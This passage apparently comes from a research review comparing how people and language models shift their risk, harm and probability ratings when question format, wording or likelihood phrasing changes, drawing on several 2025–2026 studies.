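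One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, also adds a lot to the models' variation. It used the offensive language label 20 points less often when tweets came in groups, and it often gave conflicting answers even when nothing changed. Without it, the typical variation for a single model falls to roughly 2.9 points for offensive language, slightly below the human figure, and 4.1 for hate speech. The human standard deviation is imprecise because it comes from only five layouts, and even a ratio of 1.9 could be chance. The evidence that models are more sensitive than people is therefore weak for offensive language and only somewhat better for hate speech. Anyone who relies on one model is still affected by how that model reacts to format, whatever the average across models.

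#### Whether they shift in the same direction

Reiter and colleagues stress that people and models shifted in opposite directions. Asking for the hate speech and offensive language labels together lowered people's use of the offensive language label by about 6 points. It raised the models' use of that label by 2.7 points when offensive language came first and by 1.1 points when hate speech came first.

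However, "together" meant different things in the two experiments. People saw both labels on one screen and could tick one and move on, while the models had to answer for each label. People also had to answer for each label in the layouts with two screens per tweet. It may be fairer to compare those layouts with the ones in which people went through the whole batch once for each label, which are more like separate prompts. In that comparison, answering both questions about a tweet together raised the offensive language share by about 2 points for both people and models, but the hate speech share fell by nearly 4 points for people and rose by about 1 point for models.

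Question order allows a cleaner comparison between people and models. When the offensive language question came first instead of second, people used the hate speech label 1.4 percentage points less often, while models used it 3 percentage points more often on average. The human difference could be due to chance, and two of the seven models shifted in the same direction as people. Even so, a researcher couldn't have predicted the effect on a given model from the human result.

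Reiter and colleagues also left out some things that matter for safety ratings. They kept the wording constant, although rewording a judge prompt can greatly change how many answers count as harmful. They tested no Claude or Gemini models and used only yes-or-no labels.

Models may change their ratings too little when a change in wording affects the meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared ratings of scenarios before and after such changes. Human ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, GPT-4's by 0.42 and Llama-3.1's by 1.18. CENTAUR, a version of Llama trained on data from psychology experiments, did hardly better, at 1.25. These are older models, but a judge that reacts to layout and misses changes in content would be worse than one that reacts to both.

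### When someone else supplies the probability

The tweets came without any numbers, whereas *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested how models react to a probability in the prompt. Its 240 scenarios involve decisions about health, money, careers and legal disputes, such as whether to invest $8,000 in savings in a friend's startup. The chance of a good outcome was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. Prompts with *gain wording* gave this chance, and prompts with *loss wording* gave the chance of not getting a good outcome. For example, a 60% chance of success became a 40% chance of no success.

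Seven models answered each prompt with "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rated the risk of the action from 1 to 5. The risk ratings averaged 0.29 points higher with loss wording, and the gap depended on the probability.

| Gain wording | Loss wording | Increase in risk rating with loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of success | 80% chance of no success | 0.54 |
| 40% chance of success | 60% chance of no success | 0.29 |
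| 60% chance of success | 40% chance of no success | 0.21 |
| 80% chance of success | 20% chance of no success | 0.11 |

The increase was larger when the loss wording contained a larger number. Perhaps the models gave too much weight to whichever outcome the prompt mentioned. An 80% chance of failure looks worse when the prompt states it than when it has to be inferred from a 20% chance of success.

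The models' advice changed in 32.4% of cases, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6%. The most common change was from "uncertain" with gain wording to "no" with loss wording. GPT-4o-mini changed its advice in 63% of cases, and the other six models changed theirs in 22% to 33%.

Little of this was random variation. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, switching between gain and loss wording changed the advice 34% of the time, while repeating the same prompt changed it 7% of the time.

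People's choices also depend on whether a description emphasizes gains or losses, so models resemble people here. But the experiment can't show whether the effect is larger or smaller in models, because nobody asked people to rate the same scenarios. The human raters instead read the models' answers, and judged that answers to loss wording presented the action as riskier, at 3.51 out of 5 against 3.24. So the wording affected the text of the advice as well as the models' numerical ratings.

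#### Why rewriting the probability worked better than an instruction

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on the three models. In the first, they instructed the models to work out the probabilities of both success and no success and base their advice on both, however the prompt was worded. In the second, they replaced the probability in the prompt with a sentence that gave both figures, such as 60% for success and 40% for no success.

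| Prompt | Advice changed | Increase in risk rating with loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational prompt | 34.2% | 0.36 |
| With the instruction | 22.8% | 0.15 |
| With both probabilities | 6.7% | −0.01 |

The second remedy was almost certain to work because it turns the gain wording and the loss wording into the same sentence. The model receives an identical prompt in both conditions, so any remaining difference is random. The 6.7% is close to the 7% for repeating a prompt. With the instruction, the model still receives two different texts and has to correct for the difference, which it does only partly.

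Rewriting removes the variation in wording before the model sees it, but doesn't make the model less sensitive to wording. Rewriting is useful if software can reliably find and rewrite every probability in what users type. The test also doesn't show which advice was better, since a model that consistently overestimates risk would pass.

### What models mean by "unlikely"

Harm scales often use words for likelihood, so a shift could also come from models and people understanding those words differently. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". They compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

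On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and mostly gave similar numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. The human average is misleading because some people take "possible" to mean a chance close to zero and others a chance close to 50%. Models also varied more on this word than on any other.

The paper also checks whether opposites add up to 100. If "likely" means 80%, then "unlikely" should mean 20%.

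| Pair | Sum for people | Sum for models |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely and very likely | 93 | 96 |
| Improbable and probable | 84 | 91 |
| Unlikely and likely | 85 | 96 |

The models' sums are closer to 100 because the models give higher numbers than people do, by about 3.5 points per expression on average. The gap between models and people was about 2 points larger for negative words such as "unlikely", which Petridis and colleagues highlight, than for positive words, but that could be chance. A few points' difference in how models and people interpret a word is also small compared with many of the effects of changing a scale.

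Asking for an explanation usually made individual models more consistent, but it increased the differences between models. GPT-5.4-nano sometimes reversed the scale in its explanation, and in one case gave "impossible" a probability of 90%. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes estimated the chance that anyone would type the text of the prompt, and so gave "almost certain" a probability of 1%. Human raters also misread scales, but a person seems very unlikely to make the second mistake.

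Petridis and colleagues then had models turn a number into a word and, in a fresh prompt, turn the word back into a number. On average, GPT-5.5's final number was 4.5 points from the original, and Llama 3 8B's was 27.7 points away, which is worse than answering 50 every time. With a model like Llama 3 8B, collecting likelihoods as words and converting them to percentages later would destroy most of the information.

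In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) showed nine models sets of simulated probabilities. The models picked one of seven expressions for how likely the event was, and another for how uncertain the prediction was. They usually picked the same expression when the input was the same, but they didn't reliably pick stronger expressions for higher numbers, especially for uncertainty. Performance also depended on what the numbers were said to be about, such as floods, cancer, gambling or restaurants. This resembles people's tendency to give higher likelihoods to more severe events, though the contexts differed in more than severity.

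### How the request changes the estimate

People and models also use probability scales differently. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), both rated how likely an event was to follow from a situation, using the same 0 to 100 scale labelled with descriptions such as "Somewhat unlikely" for 35 to 49. As Jhang (2026) notes in *Hearsay or Fact?*, people used the whole range, while the eight models rarely gave answers near the middle and leaned towards the two ends.

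Jhang tested whether the question format affects how often models answer at the ends of the scale. Models gave a single probability in one format and five weighted estimates, which Jhang averaged, in the other. Asking for five estimates reduced the share of answers at the ends in all 15 model configurations, by 7 to 39 percentage points. With the answers more spread out, a prevalence estimate would depend more on the exact cut-off.

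The five-estimate format made some models less responsive to evidence. When Jhang gave the models a sentence that made a statement more or less likely, their probabilities moved in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 points, depending on the configuration. The effect of switching to five estimates ranged from reducing this movement by 13.7 points to increasing it by 0.5. No human data exist on how far the probabilities should have moved, so a smaller movement isn't necessarily worse.

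Other tests have a clearer correct answer. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) told models how a situation had turned out and then asked for the probability of that outcome, so the answer should have been 100%. When models gave five estimates instead of one, the average error of GPT-OSS-120B rose by 10.7 points, while that of Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell by 4.2.

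In a further experiment on probability problems with known answers, Jhang measured the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them. Asking for weights raised the average error by 2.8 points. Whether the weights were then used or ignored in averaging the same five estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 points. The request therefore changed the estimates themselves, and no later calculation with the weights would have corrected the error. In the terms used for human raters, this is a change in the judgment rather than a relabelling of the scale.

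Models may also copy a percentage from the prompt, as some people seem to have done when rating COVID-19 risks. In Jhang's experiments, far fewer answers matched a number in the problem when the scale had a smaller maximum, such as 0 to 7, but the answers also became less accurate.

### Counts out of 100

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) explains that people tend to see a risk as greater when they read it as a frequency rather than a percentage. Research on language models has examined related effects but has not tested this one directly.

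Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, had six models imitate individual participants from an earlier study, using information about each person. They compared the models with the real participants on 16 effects, including well-known biases. Each model reproduced between 5 and 11 of the effects, and none showed denominator neglect. If that holds for harm ratings, a judge shouldn't find "200 in 1000" more alarming than "20 in 100".

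This result may not apply to harm ratings, because such tasks usually have a correct answer that a model can calculate. A model can calculate which of two bowls gives better odds of drawing a red bean, but not how risky a 10% chance of harm is on a scale from 1 to 5. The findings on gain and loss wording are another reason for caution. None of the DeepSeek models in Zhang and Ma's study showed the classic framing effect, yet all seven models in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* gave higher risk ratings with loss wording. The two studies used different models and tasks, but passing a textbook test of a bias doesn't show that a model is free of that bias on other tasks.

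Natural frequencies help people solve Bayesian problems, but current models have little room to improve on them. Jhang gave models problems that used probabilities in some versions and counts out of 10,000 in others. In one example, the base rate is 10%, and a test detects 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others, so a positive result is correct half the time. The models made so few errors when they gave a single answer that Jhang dropped the planned hypothesis tests on these problems.

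Earlier models were less reliable. *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations* (Araya, 2025) gave three models a puzzle about a card that is next to a cat 90% of the time. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when the card isn't. The cat says the card is somewhere else. In 100 cases, it would say this 18 times when the card is next to it and 9 times when the card isn't, so the chance that the card is next to the cat is 18/27, or 67%.

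When the prompt suggested natural frequencies, the models used them inconsistently and kept returning to percentages. OpenAI's o3-mini solved the puzzle correctly with a formula and again with counts. DeepSeek R1 switched between the two formats and answered 50%. The study used only one puzzle and ran most prompts once per model, so it gives limited support to Araya's comparison of this behavior to a phobia. A simpler reading is that the models could convert counts to percentages and mostly calculated with percentages. If a language model judge does the same with harm ratings, the question format may have little effect on its ratings.

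### The missing direct test

No published experiment seems to have had models rate the same harmful items in four formats: risk, probability, a count out of 100, and severity. Such an experiment would show whether the format changes how high models rate the items or how they rank them. Running it with people too would show whether their ratings shift in the same way as the models' ratings.

The safety evaluations that come closest to testing this don't compare question formats. Kempermann and colleagues' judge rated likelihood and severity separately but in the same evaluation, and it never expressed likelihood as a percentage or a count. When the judge had a user's profile, the likelihood scale covered harm to that user, while the severity scale stayed the same. Yuan and colleagues' judge considered likelihood and severity but recorded only one number, so their results can't show how separate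 questions would have changed the ratings.

Of the experiments described here, only the tweet experiment compares how question design affects people and models on the same safety-related items, and it doesn't involve likelihood. The other findings apply only by analogy. Gain and loss wording changes which outcome a prompt mentions, not whether the probability is expressed as a percentage or a count. The research on words such as "unlikely" examines their meaning without applying them to a harmful item, and a Bayesian problem has a right answer, unlike a harm rating.

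Comparing people and models in a single format doesn't show how much either group's ratings would change in another. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models gave lower cybersecurity risk ratings than human experts, although the two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.81. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), models were far more concerned than people about moral and health risks. Models can therefore rate risks higher or lower than people do, depending on the subject.

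#### Reasons to expect similar or different shifts

The main reason to expect similar shifts is that models learn from human writing, and some judges also learn from human ratings, including any distortions in them. If writers tend to use "1 in 5" in warnings and "20%" in neutral reports, a model could learn to associate counts with danger without picturing the victims. Models have learned something like this for "likely" and "unlikely", since the numbers they assign to these words are close to human averages.

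A number's format can affect a judgment even when the person or model making the judgment can easily convert the number. The main reason to expect models to differ from people is that a model can trivially convert 10 in 100 to 10%. It is just as easy for a model to turn a 60% chance of success into a 40% chance of no success, yet switching between those two changed the models' advice about a third of the time. Most of the effect remained even when the models were instructed to work out both figures. Similarly, the forensic clinicians who were more reluctant to discharge Mr. Jones when they read "20 of every 100" surely knew that this is 20%.

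Question format may also affect reading and answering differently. People's estimates of COVID-19 likelihoods were proportionally lower when they answered out of 1,000 than out of 100, but GPT-5-mini's average quality score was proportionally almost the same on scales of 0 to 10 and 0 to 1000. A model may therefore adjust to the total better than people do, but this comparison is limited because the people estimated likelihoods and the model rated quality. Models also adjust badly to some unusual scales.

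Correcting a model's answers using data from people would therefore be risky. Suppose people answer 20% to a percentage question and 12 out of 100 to a count question about the same item. A researcher might multiply all counts by 20/12 to make the two formats comparable. If a model answers 20 in both formats, this correction would raise its count from 20 to 33 and create a format effect where there was none.
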